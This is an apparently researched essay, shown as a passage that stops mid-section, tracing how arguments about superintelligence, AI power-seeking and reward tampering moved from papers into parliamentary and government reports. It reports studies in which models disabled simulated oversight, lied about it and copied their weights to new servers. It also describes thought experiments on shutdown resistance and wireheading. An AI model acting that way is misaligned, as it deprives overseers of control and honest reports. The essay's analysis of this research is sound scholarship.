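# How speculative claims about AI catastrophe travel from academic papers into government policy

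## What counts as a speculative AI catastrophe claim, and how claims reach governments

The worry that people could lose control of intelligent machines is about as old as computing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, founding figures of the field. For decades, people developed the idea mainly in philosophy papers, small journals and online forums. Ministers, legislators and officials now repeat versions of it in speeches, bills and commissioned reports. Four terms recur in these documents, and writers do not always use them in the same sense.

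An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Examples include a disease that kills everyone and a world in which people survive but AI systems make every important decision and nobody can take that power back.

A speculative claim concerns a harm that nobody has yet observed and rests on argument, models or expert judgement. One example is Leonard Dung's conclusion, in a 2024 paper, that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. AI-generated scams, by contrast, are a documented harm. "Speculative" describes the evidence and does not mean the claim is false. Some people still dislike the label. The Institute for Security and Technology, for example, objects in *AI Loss of Control Risk* that policy circles treat loss of control as close to science fiction. Governments deciding whether to act on speculative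 claims face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for proof may leave society exposed.

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

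Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. One example would be a system that has copied itself onto servers its operators cannot find and keeps running after they switch off the original. Bengio and colleagues use the term only when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Apollo Research, which studies AI risks, found that some definitions include failures already occurring in current systems, while others cover only highly advanced AI or superintelligence (AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks). According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), much of the writing on the subject never defines "control". Without an agreed definition, a speaker can cite a minor malfunction as evidence of loss of control and then use the same term to mean extinction.

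### Three kinds of support

A conditional argument reasons from premises that may not hold. The best-known one about AI catastrophe concerns power-seeking. If developers build AI systems that plan towards goals, some of those goals conflict with what people want, and money, computing power and freedom from shutdown help with almost any goal, then a capable enough system will tend to gather power and resist correction. If nobody stops it in time, people lose control. Someone who gives each of these four conditions an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, is committed to about 41 per cent for the whole chain (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Dropping the conditions turns the argument into a flat prediction. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) calls this a "radical foreshortening of the conditional", a phrase borrowed from Alfred Nordmann.

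Philosophers still dispute the premises. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticizes recent versions of the argument and calls for support as strong as the policy interest the argument now attracts. Bengio and colleagues keep the conditional form in their chapter on loss of control. A system would need the capability to undermine control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. They attribute experts' disagreement to differing views on these points.

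Several papers that Bareis and colleagues read cite an older expert survey by Grace and colleagues, in which respondents on average gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2061. The survey is direct evidence of what the respondents believed when they answered. As evidence about AI, it is only as good as their forecasting, and the result depends on who replied and how the researchers worded the question.

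An experiment can show that an AI model is capable of a behaviour under conditions that researchers set. Bengio and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when confronted, made false statements about what they had done. One model also copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers. Such results do not establish how often a behaviour occurs outside the laboratory or whether it carries over to stronger systems. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged the evidence on whether it carries over insufficient. Researchers have been narrowing this gap in the evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, lists recent studies of autonomous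 replication and resistance to shutdown as a way to make risk assessment more concrete.

### What the peer-reviewed papers assume

Bareis and colleagues, who work at universities in Switzerland and Germany, set out to find the unstated assumptions in the academic literature. On 27 September 2024 they searched two scholarly databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for works that combined AI with phrases such as "existential risk" or "human extinction", or that mentioned "rogue AI". The search returned 233 items, or 188 without duplicates. The team kept 110 after reading the abstracts, and 81 after at least two of the three reviewers had read each paper in full. All 81 are peer-reviewed papers in English with AI existential risk as their main subject.

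Many of the 81 papers treat humans and machines as rivals on a single scale and measure progress by victories at chess or Go and scores on standard tests. A considerable share tie loss of control to machines becoming conscious, sentient or autonomous, and tend to assume that this will happen without showing how. The papers poorly define "artificial general intelligence", which roughly means AI that matches people across most tasks. Numerical estimates are very common; one author gives a 5 per cent probability that developers will build artificial general intelligence within the next few years. Bareis and colleagues argue that such figures make guesses look precise and turn their authors into "experts". The papers take rising capabilities as a given, and almost none discuss chips, investment, ownership or politics.

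The reviewers call the plausibility of AI escaping human control "highly contested", and their own sample contains the dispute. Thorstad, for instance, argues in it that theories of runaway growth in machine intelligence overlook bottlenecks and physical limits. Such critics are a small minority of the 81, but Bareis and colleagues side with them, describing these futures as speculative "wishful worries" that policymakers need not treat as a priority. Bareis and colleagues also endorse the crowding-out claim, which holds that attention to existential risk reduces attention to harms AI already causes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls the causal steps in that claim into question.

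That verdict is stronger than their method supports. A paper may be right even if it leaves an assumption undefended. The search also excluded blogs and books, where much of the debate takes place, and the reviewers concede that many critics seem to publish outside the two databases. The search ended before the experiments on deceptive behaviour that Bengio and colleagues list as new since January 2025. The finding about consciousness has little bearing on the official literature, since Bengio and colleagues define the relevant capabilities by observable behaviour and assume nothing about inner experience.

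### Routes into government

*Activism by the AI Community* (2020), an early inventory of tactics, describes how AI researchers and campaigners press their views by framing issues, talking privately with decision-makers, campaigning in the media and sending submissions to government inquiries. Governments have since opened two more routes by commissioning reports and appointing people from the field.

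Press coverage carries these claims to officials who do not read philosophy journals. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* links regular news coverage of existential risk to policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic turning to the AI safety community for solutions.

Open letters give journalists and officials a short text signed by well-known people. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco gathered signatures for a statement on extinction risk. Campaign groups also brief lawmakers face to face. ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, began doing this systematically in the UK in November 2024. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* describes the usual briefing as a one-to-one meeting about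 extinction risk, followed by a request to support binding regulation in public. By March 2026 the group had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). ControlAI also drafted a bill to prevent the development of superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the UK Parliament. Bills of this type very rarely become law, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

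Committee testimony puts a claim on the official record under a witness's name. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed 15 hours of testimony from six hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, and found that senators often dropped the witnesses' caveats. At the first hearing, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the company's tools might "one day" help with problems such as curing cancer, but that current systems could not. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, named curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Leach documents this for promised benefits, which makes it likely, but does not prove, that senators treat warnings the same way.

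Governments can also commission a report. One such report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Over 100 experts contributed to it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. It contains ready-made definitions for officials, including one of loss of control, but no policy recommendations.

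Claims also reach governments through people. Members of the AI safety community now work across technology companies, universities and policy organisations, according to *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. In October 2024 the European Commission appointed Bengio to chair one of the working groups on its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Politicians also join advocacy campaigns. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that Luciana Berger, a former MP who now sits in the House of Lords, is leading a push through ControlAI for Britain to recognise AI as a security threat.

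The form of a claim affects how likely it is to reach governments by any of these routes. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) partly attributes the AI safety community's success with governments to its practical proposals and its tests with measurable results, because policymakers tend to favour numbers. If so, a survey percentage should reach policy more easily than an argument with several steps.

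### Tracing a claim

Citations are the most direct evidence of a claim's path, but they are usually missing. *Science cited in policy documents* (2024) estimates that policy documents cite only about 3.9 per cent of scientific publications, and the citations tend to come late. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) brings together counts from a different database, which were lower, at 0.32 and 1.12 per cent. Ideas from online forums are probably even harder to trace, since *Which kind of research papers influence policymaking* (Dorta-González, 2025) found that policy documents less often cite papers that owe their influence mainly to social media.

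A citation is also little evidence of why officials used a source. *Quantifying the Relevance of Youth Research Cited in the US Policy Documents* (2025) describes a study of injury-compensation policy in the Australian state of Victoria, which found that every reference supported the policy. That pattern is consistent with officials choosing the policy first and the evidence afterwards. Overton, which runs a large database of policy documents, calls policy citations "one narrow measure of evidence use".

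Repeated wording helps trace how claims reach governments. More than 100 UK parliamentarians support ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which reuses the phrase "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" from the 2023 extinction statement but omits its comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, echoed the 2023 statement in a speech to the European Parliament that September. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* and Bengio and colleagues' report define loss of control in nearly the same words.

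Dates show the order in which the documents appeared and rule out any supposed source that came too late. Witness lists show who could have presented a claim to legislators in person. For example, witnesses at the Canadian Parliament's hearings on AI risk included ControlAI staff, as well as Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute.

Even an exact match of wording establishes only policy uptake, meaning that the claim appeared in an official document, speech, budget or law. Influence means that the decision would have been different without the claim. An official may have borrowed a phrase to justify a decision already made, or two drafters may have copied from a third text. Commentators readily infer influence from uptake. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, inferred the community's "political relevance and influence" partly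 from a section on risks in a US Senate working group's plan for AI policy. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared one manifesto from each of three camps in the AI debate and argued, more cautiously, that such narratives could narrow the options governments consider. Andrea credits ControlAI's work with bringing about the Canadian hearings, but a campaign group has an interest in saying so, and records of who proposed the hearings would be better evidence.

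Seven cases can be traced from a datable source to an official document. They are the argument about superintelligence, a 2022 journal paper on reward-seeking agents, a survey figure about AI researchers, the 2023 extinction statement, warnings about AI and biological or chemical weapons, a thought experiment and a staged test that people retold as real events, and the extinction warnings heard in Washington in September 2026. Selecting cases this way favours claims that succeeded, because claims that no government took up leave no official document to find.

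## Superintelligence: from philosophy papers to the first government reports, 1965–2018

The argument that superintelligent machines could escape human control developed over more than forty years, in a computing yearbook, a cybernetics volume and the proceedings of a small conference. I. J. Good argued that machine intelligence might grow very fast. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, argued that a highly intelligent machine could have a worthless goal. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, explained why such a machine would tend to resist shutdown. All three attached conditions to their claims. When a British parliamentary committee reported on AI in 2016, it covered this argument only by quoting one sentence from an article by Stephen Hawking and three other scientists.

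### Good's intelligence explosion

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), published in volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*, opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War, defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could in turn design a better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

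Good's reasoning shows that one improvement could lead to another, but not at what rate. The argument needs a premise about how much each redesign adds, which the famous passage leaves out. If the first redesign adds 10 points of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds 20 points (10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on), and there is no explosion. If each redesign adds at least as much as the last, ability grows without limit.

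Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the passage almost always leave out its opening sentence and the condition about docility. A web page of Good's quotations, for instance, puts a full stop where the condition should begin. Bostrom's 2014 book keeps the condition, as an excerpt on Bookmate shows. Without the opening sentence, readers miss that Good wanted the machine built soon, and without the condition they miss his warning.

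Good's view changed over time. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he had already written that the outcome could be "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. In 1998, in a biographical note written for an award ceremony but not read out there, he suspected that "survival" in the 1965 sentence should become "extinction", because international competition would stop people from preventing a machine takeover. Barrat found the note among papers kept by Good's assistant. Good had also thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but his argument about what would follow if one were built does not depend on it.

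The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge discussed the intelligence explosion in a 1993 essay and made human extinction a central concern. According to Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Vinge wrote of the "physical extinction of the human race" as a possible result if people could neither prevent nor confine the explosion.

### Bostrom's paperclips

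*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), a six-page paper in a volume from the International Institute of Advanced Studies in Systems Research and Cybernetics, warned against assuming that a very clever machine would have human motives. A superintelligence might have no goal except to serve humanity. It might also have no goal except to make as many paperclips as possible, and would then resist any attempt to change that goal. The paper later describes an accident in which well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in the goal system, and the machine starts turning first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

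Bostrom later named the underlying idea the orthogonality thesis. Burden et al. summarise it as the claim that any goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, where intelligence means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. Bostrom's wording in a 2012 paper was slightly weaker, qualified by "more or less" and "in principle". Both versions are claims about what is possible, not about how likely developers are to build a machine with a terrible goal. Someone can accept either version while believing that ordinary engineering would nearly always produce tolerable goals.

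The 2003 paper is full of qualifications. Bostrom called it a "cartoonish sketch" and allowed that superintelligence might take much longer than a few decades. He argued that a machine will protect its top goal because replacing that goal would make achieving it less likely. He limited this argument to machines with a definite, clearly identified top goal and noted that humans may not have one.

The paper also ends by recommending that people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", which later campaigners against superintelligence would reject. Bostrom reasoned that a friendly superintelligence could protect people from other dangers, above all the use of advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive the risks of both, so the overall risk seemed lowest if people followed his recommendation.

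### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro (2007) put *The Basic AI Drives* online in November 2007, and IOS Press published it the following February in the proceedings of the First AGI (artificial general intelligence) Conference. At a workshop in Memphis in March 2008, Omohundro explained the paper using the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a revised transcript, predicts that unless its designers are very careful, the robot will resist shutdown, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

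The reasoning is an ordinary expected-value calculation. Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running and none if somebody switches it off. An action that raises its chance of staying on by 10 percentage points is worth 100 expected wins. A robot that always picks the option with the most expected wins will take that action, even with no fear of death, unless doing so loses more than 100 expected wins elsewhere. Extra energy, matter, space and time also help with chess, as they do with almost any goal, and a robot that values only chess gives no weight to the people who lose them.

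Omohundro called these tendencies drives and defined them as present "unless explicitly counteracted", which is a large qualification. Omohundro also limited the argument to "sufficiently advanced" systems and claimed only that "almost all" of those protect their goals. The listed exceptions include a system that adopts a taste for revenge, even to its own detriment, because advertising that taste deters attackers. The talk also describes a robot whose designers told it to maximise the number in its register of wins, and which could therefore stop playing and raise the number directly. A related argument about reward later reached the UK Parliament, after 2022.

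Counteracting an AI system's drive to avoid shutdown is difficult. Burden et al. describe work by Soares and colleagues on a system with an off button. If the designers give shutdown too little value, the system has a reason to stop people pressing the button, and if they give it too much, the system has a reason to make people press it. If they make the system indifferent to shutdown, it has a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

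The paperclip catastrophe depends on all three authors' claims. If machine intelligence grew slowly, people might catch a badly designed machine while it was still weak. If intelligence led to good values, the machine would stop making paperclips. And if the machine did not tend to resist correction, people could correct it.

### The press, the book and the open letter

The argument moved beyond the specialist literature in April 2014, when Hot Air's *Why there will be a robot uprising* quoted Omohundro on the chess robot and told readers that the more logical a robot is, "the more likely it is to fight you to the death". That sentence omits the qualification that a careful designer could prevent the fight. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) also shortened the argument, to the claim that if your goal is good chess and being off means no chess, you should try to stay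 on. Its conclusion, "So chess robots should be self-protective", omits the limit to advanced systems.

Hawking, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published the article that mattered most for the official record in *The Huffington Post*, also in April 2014. Russell's name mattered because he had co-written the standard AI textbook and nobody could call him an outsider. The four credited Good with the idea of machines that repeatedly improve their own design. They wrote that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, and its long-term impact on whether anyone can control it at all.

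Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* followed that summer. It brought together the intelligence explosion, the orthogonality thesis and the basic AI drives. It gave human-level machine intelligence a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, but allowed for much earlier or much later dates. Burden et al. note that Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book, and think the publicity may have contributed to the later growth in research and funding. Musk recommended it on Twitter in August 2014, calling AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and said in October that with AI "we are summoning the demon".

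In January 2015, Hawking, Musk and many AI researchers signed a much calmer open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute. The letter called for more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial and did not mention extinction. A longer research agenda published with it covered the control of advanced systems as well as nearer-term problems. By early 2015, an official could encounter the argument in a philosopher's book, a research programme or a remark comparing AI to a demon.

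### The Commons committee

British MPs heard Musk's remark about the demon first. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee began an inquiry into robotics and AI in March 2016, and its chair, Nicola Blackwood, opened the first hearing, on 24 May, by quoting him. The committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) records that Nick Jennings, a computer scientist representing the Royal Society, replied that narrow AI was already in everyday use, while the general kind seen in films was "an extremely long way away". Another MP, Jim Dowd, asked whether people feared an entity "that we may not be able to control". Philip Nelson, who chaired Research Councils UK, called such fears understandable and talked about regulation and driverless cars. Blackwood closed the session by drawing the panel back from "the apocalyptic abyss".

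The second panel included Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded at Oxford. Asked how close general-purpose machines were, Cotton-Barratt said it was extremely hard to be confident. In several surveys, he said, the average expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and maybe a 10 per cent chance of arriving in the 2020s. He added that people who choose to work in the field may be optimists. Blackwood turned to the next witness and began, "the potential for artificial general intelligence in the 2020s is 10%", leaving out the surveys, the "maybe" and the warning about optimists.

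Cotton-Barratt then told the committee that it was too early for a definitive answer to many of the long-term questions, "and as legislators you should not be trying to create one". He said they should support research and write rules for current technology that would still work if systems became far more capable.

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, published on 12 October 2016, deals with general AI in one paragraph of its introduction. The MPs wrote that nobody had yet developed it, and that people still debated when it might arrive and whether it was possible at all. They then quoted Hawking and colleagues, who had written that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake ever". They cited the *Huffington Post* article for this, but not Good's essay, Bostrom's paper or book,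 or Omohundro. A reader of the paragraph learns that someone eminent was worried, but not what about, because it omits the intelligence explosion, the machines' goals and their resistance to shutdown.

Parts of the argument appear elsewhere in the report, under other headings. In the chapter on ethics, the MPs described work by Google DeepMind and Oxford researchers on a "kill switch", code that would let people interrupt an AI system without the system learning to avoid the interruption. This is Omohundro's problem, but the MPs presented it as an engineering project and did not explain why a system might learn to avoid being interrupted. Their source was a BBC News story. In the same paragraph, they cited a technical paper on alignment directly, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, but they did not cite the reasoning behind much of alignment research.

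The committee's footnotes also cite "Frankenstein's paperclips", a June 2016 article from *The Economist* that opens with Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment. The MPs used the article as a source on Google's photo software labelling black people as gorillas. Innovation Toronto reposted the article as *Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control*.

The MPs treated the witnesses in much the same way. They quoted Cotton-Barratt on transparency, medical data and Britain's lead in research, and the Global Priorities Project, a partner of the Future of Humanity Institute, on jobs. When it announced its researchers' contribution, Oxford Martin School (2016) highlighted transparency, bias and accountability as the report's themes. Michael Osborne, an Oxford machine-learning researcher who later co-wrote the 2022 paper on reward, appeared before the House of Commons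 Science and Technology Committee that June, and the MPs quoted him on automation and on how hard it is to interpret algorithms.

The existential-risk organisations may have influenced the MPs more with one proposal than with their argument. In joint written evidence, four of them asked for a commission modelled on Mary Warnock's inquiry into IVF in the 1980s. The MPs recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose duties would include advising on any regulation needed to limit AI's progression. But the innovation foundation Nesta had proposed a similar body, and Jennings had praised the Warnock model at the hearing, so the recommendation cannot be credited to the four organisations on this evidence.

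The press brought back some of the drama, which the committee had not encouraged. *The Independent* headlined its story *Government is completely unprepared for the coming robot takeover, MPs warn* (Griffin, 2016), though the story mainly reported that the government had no strategy for workers' skills. In the committee's press notice, which Wired-Gov carried as *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016), the interim chair, Tania Mathias, said AI had "some way to go" before it resembled *Star Wars*.

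### Washington, Strasbourg and the Lords

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which the White House published on the same day as the Commons report, gave a fuller account of the argument. It described the intelligence explosion and a dystopian version of it in which people lose control or die out. The National Science and Technology Council committee that wrote it agreed with the prevailing private-sector view that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. The committee reasoned that the government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified, starting with the safety, security and privacy problems that already existed.

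In the European Parliament the claim shrank between drafts. The Legal Affairs Committee's draft report on robotics, from May 2016, raised the possibility that AI could overtake human intellectual capacity within a few decades, and that this could threaten humanity's control of its creation and even the survival of the species. The resolution that the full Parliament adopted in February 2017 kept only the possibility that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. The few decades had become "the long term", and the threat to survival had disappeared. The recital named no source. (The Commons committee had the draft in its footnotes as well, as an example of European work on governance.)

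In April 2018, the House of Lords committee on AI published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* The committee mentioned superintelligent machines but set them aside, judging that the real opportunities and risks were more mundane but still pressing.

### Why nobody acted, and whether they should have

These documents contain several possible reasons why officials did not take up the argument, though they do not record the officials' motives. Expert witnesses said general AI was far in the future. The Commons inquiry had asked for evidence on jobs, economic opportunities, research funding and social, legal and ethical issues, and the MPs already had driverless cars and hospital data to consider. They also worried that Britain was falling behind in robotics and judged it "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations".

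The advocates had not asked for much. Bostrom had wanted superintelligence to arrive early, the open letter called for research, and Cotton-Barratt advised legislators against settling the long-term questions. A minister who took the argument entirely seriously in 2016 would have found a case for research grants and a commission, but hardly anything to put in a bill. It is therefore misleading to describe the inaction as a simple rejection of the argument.

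The main objection from AI researchers was also that superintelligence was far off. Andrew Ng, a leading figure in machine learning, compared worrying about hostile superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Hawking and colleagues had already argued that if an alien civilisation announced it would arrive in a few decades, nobody would just tell it to call on arrival. Cotton-Barratt made a more careful argument to the committee. He said that for most technologies it would be too early to do safety research, because the work gets easier once there is something to test, but that AI's effects could be so extreme that the research was worth starting anyway.

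Much of the dispute was therefore about when preparation becomes useful, and Ng's side had a fair point that it was difficult to study machines that did not exist. Its view that such machines were far off has held up less well. By 2023 Burden et al. were describing language models as approaching general-purpose systems. That makes "an extremely long way away" much less reassuring, though it does not establish that an intelligence explosion will happen.

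Another objection came from *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems at Utrecht University, which argued that a program's goals have no meaning outside the space it searches. A chess program searches through chess positions, and the power switch is not part of any position, so the program cannot plan to protect it. This is right about chess programs, and it counts against Omohundro's one-sentence version, but not against the 2008 version, which concerned systems that can model how their actions affect the world, including themselves.

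Burden et al. raise the harder problem that humans, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously behave like the machines Bostrom and Omohundro pictured, which consistently maximise a single measure of value. Omohundro had argued that inconsistent preferences waste resources and invite exploitation, so a self-improving system would tend to remove them. For example, a person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can pay for travel forever and end up no better off. When the four reports appeared, it was an open question whether real AI systems would remove such inconsistencies, and how completely. None of the committees needed to answer it to reach its conclusions.

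## A 2022 journal paper on reward-seeking agents and the UK Parliament

Omohundro's chess robot could stop playing and raise its own count of wins. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, published in the peer-reviewed journal *AI Magazine*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argued that a sufficiently advanced AI system would probably do something similar with whatever reward its makers gave it, and that humanity would probably not survive the result. Cohen was a doctoral student at Oxford, working with Osborne. Hutter was a professor at the Australian National University and a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, a connection that soon caused a dispute. In January 2023, Cohen and Osborne explained the danger to the Commons committee that had heard from Osborne in 2016.

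### The box and the camera

The argument concerns reinforcement learning agents, which are AI systems trained to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. Cohen and Hutter explained it to a general audience in an article for *The Conversation*, which The Decoder republished. They began with William Thompson, a pathologist who wondered in 1933 how to assign two untested treatments to a series of patients to cure the most people. Each patient also provides information about which treatment works. A reinforcement learning agent is in much the same position, because it starts without knowing how its actions affect its rewards and has to find out by acting.

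Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is. The agent's makers point a camera at the box and reward the agent according to the number. They hope the agent will raise the number by improving the world.

After a while, the agent has a record in which its reward always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera recorded, because the camera was pointing at the box. Its experience therefore fits equally well with reward depending on the number on the box or on the number the camera records. The agent can get more reward only by making the world better if the first explanation is right, but it can get more by changing what the camera records if the second is right.

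The agent can test whether its reward is the number on the box or the number the camera sees by holding a piece of paper in front of the camera. Say the box reads 0.6 and the paper reads 1. The camera sees the 1, and the agent remembers a reward of 1. If the reward were the number on the box, it would have been 0.6, so the agent discards that explanation and concentrates on what the camera sees.

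No experiment can rule out the camera explanation, because everything the agent learns about its reward reaches it through the camera. Its makers could send a low number whenever they caught it cheating, but the agent would receive that number through the camera too. Cohen and colleagues make the general point by distinguishing a message from what it refers to. People send a large reward to tell the agent that something in the world has pleased them. The agent may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them, and "no observation can refute that". Researchers sometimes call the resulting behaviour wireheading.

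A rational agent runs the test only if it expects to gain. Suppose it gives the camera explanation just a 1 per cent chance and would lose at most one step's reward, or 0.6, by running the test. If the camera explanation is right, the agent can use the paper to get an extra 0.4 at every later step. Over 1,000 steps that comes to about 400, and 1 per cent of 400 is 4, far more than the agent would lose by testing. An agent that plans only 10 steps ahead expects to gain about 0.04, so it leaves the camera alone. The argument therefore applies to agents that plan over the long term.

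So far the agent is useless but harmless. It becomes dangerous when it tries to keep the 1 in place. An asteroid, a cosmic ray or a person who wants the paper removed could always interfere with the camera. Using more energy can always reduce that risk a little further, and an agent that values only its reward has no better use for the energy. People need some of the same energy to grow food. Cohen and Hutter concluded that if such an agent could gain enough power, and could beat people in a direct contest, there would be "no energy available for us to survive".

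This last step requires an agent that pursues every increase, however small, in its chance of keeping its reward. An agent that stopped at 99.99 per cent could leave people most of the planet.

### The six assumptions

Cohen defended the paper's assumptions one by one in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay for a prize offered by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund. In plain terms, they are:

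1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking up explanations of how its environment works.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It does not start with a strong bias against the idea that reward comes from the physical signal.
4. An experiment that separates the two explanations is possible, and is cheap whichever one is true.
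5. If nobody can conceive of a theoretical argument that something is impossible, an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in any contest that it is possible to win.

Roughly speaking, the first four lead the agent to tamper with its reward, and the last two turn the tampering into a catastrophe.

Cohen described cases in which some of the assumptions fail. An agent that has only ever seen chessboards would probably violate the third assumption, because "the world is a chessboard" is a much simpler theory than one involving the Earth, a computer and a memory cell that records wins. An agent with a short planning horizon may violate the fourth, as in the example with 10 steps. Sealing an agent in a room with its human operator until the task ends might violate the fifth. Cohen expected few developers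 to take such precautions by accident, since an agent that plans far ahead in the real world is more useful.

The paper also discusses several proposed remedies besides short planning horizons. One is to train the system to imitate people. Another is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent works out what people want by watching what they choose. Cohen did not think inverse reinforcement learning would help by itself, because the agent observes human choices through some physical channel, which it can also tamper with.

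In the essay, Cohen estimated the chance of catastrophe, assuming that developers deploy artificial general intelligence by 2070. He gave a 20 per cent chance that governments would successfully enforce laws against the dangerous kind of agent, 15 per cent that a small group would stop everyone else by ordinary means, and 13 per cent that a group would do so with a very advanced AI of its own. He gave another 3 per cent to the possibility that almost nobody would run such an agent carelessly, and 10 per cent to the possibility that every carelessly built agent would happen to break at least one assumption. The total is 61 per cent, leaving a 39 per cent chance of catastrophe. Cohen deliberately chose figures that were generous to optimists, and added them as if no two of these outcomes could happen together.

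The result depends on guesses, and changing two or three of them could alter it greatly. But it does explain what Cohen did next, since legislation was the most promising single route to survival on his list.

### Whether trained systems pursue reward

Some alignment researchers reject the idea that an agent would try to work out where its reward comes from. Alex Turner argued in a 2022 post, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that reward is a tool developers use in training to strengthen whatever computation came just before it. On this view, a system rewarded for winning at chess may end up with winning as its goal and never consider reward at all. Similarly, most people do not spend their lives trying to get as much dopamine as possible.

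Cohen answered with the example of an agent that is dropped into one unfamiliar video game after another and plays each 50 times. To do well, it has to pursue reward deliberately, treating early rewards as evidence of what counts as success, working out what produces them and then producing more. Cohen argued that a capable agent that found this worked in new games would consider it elsewhere and find that it worked there too. People have inborn drives, such as sexual attraction, that did not come from past rewards, so their indifference to dopamine is poor evidence about a system shaped by reward alone.

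Cohen wanted readers to conclude "that's that then", but the reply does not justify that conclusion. The video games show that a highly capable agent must be able to reason about reward when a task demands it, but not that reward becomes its goal in every other setting. An agent could use the strategy in games while pursuing something else outside them. The point about inborn drives weakens the comparison with people, but the objection can hold without it. Experiments are needed to determine what training actually produces, and in 2022 few were available to either side.

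*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether a language model follows what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. The team made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain coding style and that users prefer the opposite style. The other learned the reverse. The documents described only what the grader rewarded and what users preferred, never how a model behaved, so neither copy could imitate behavior it had read about. The researchers counted it as reward-seeking if each copy then wrote code in the style it believed the grader rewarded.

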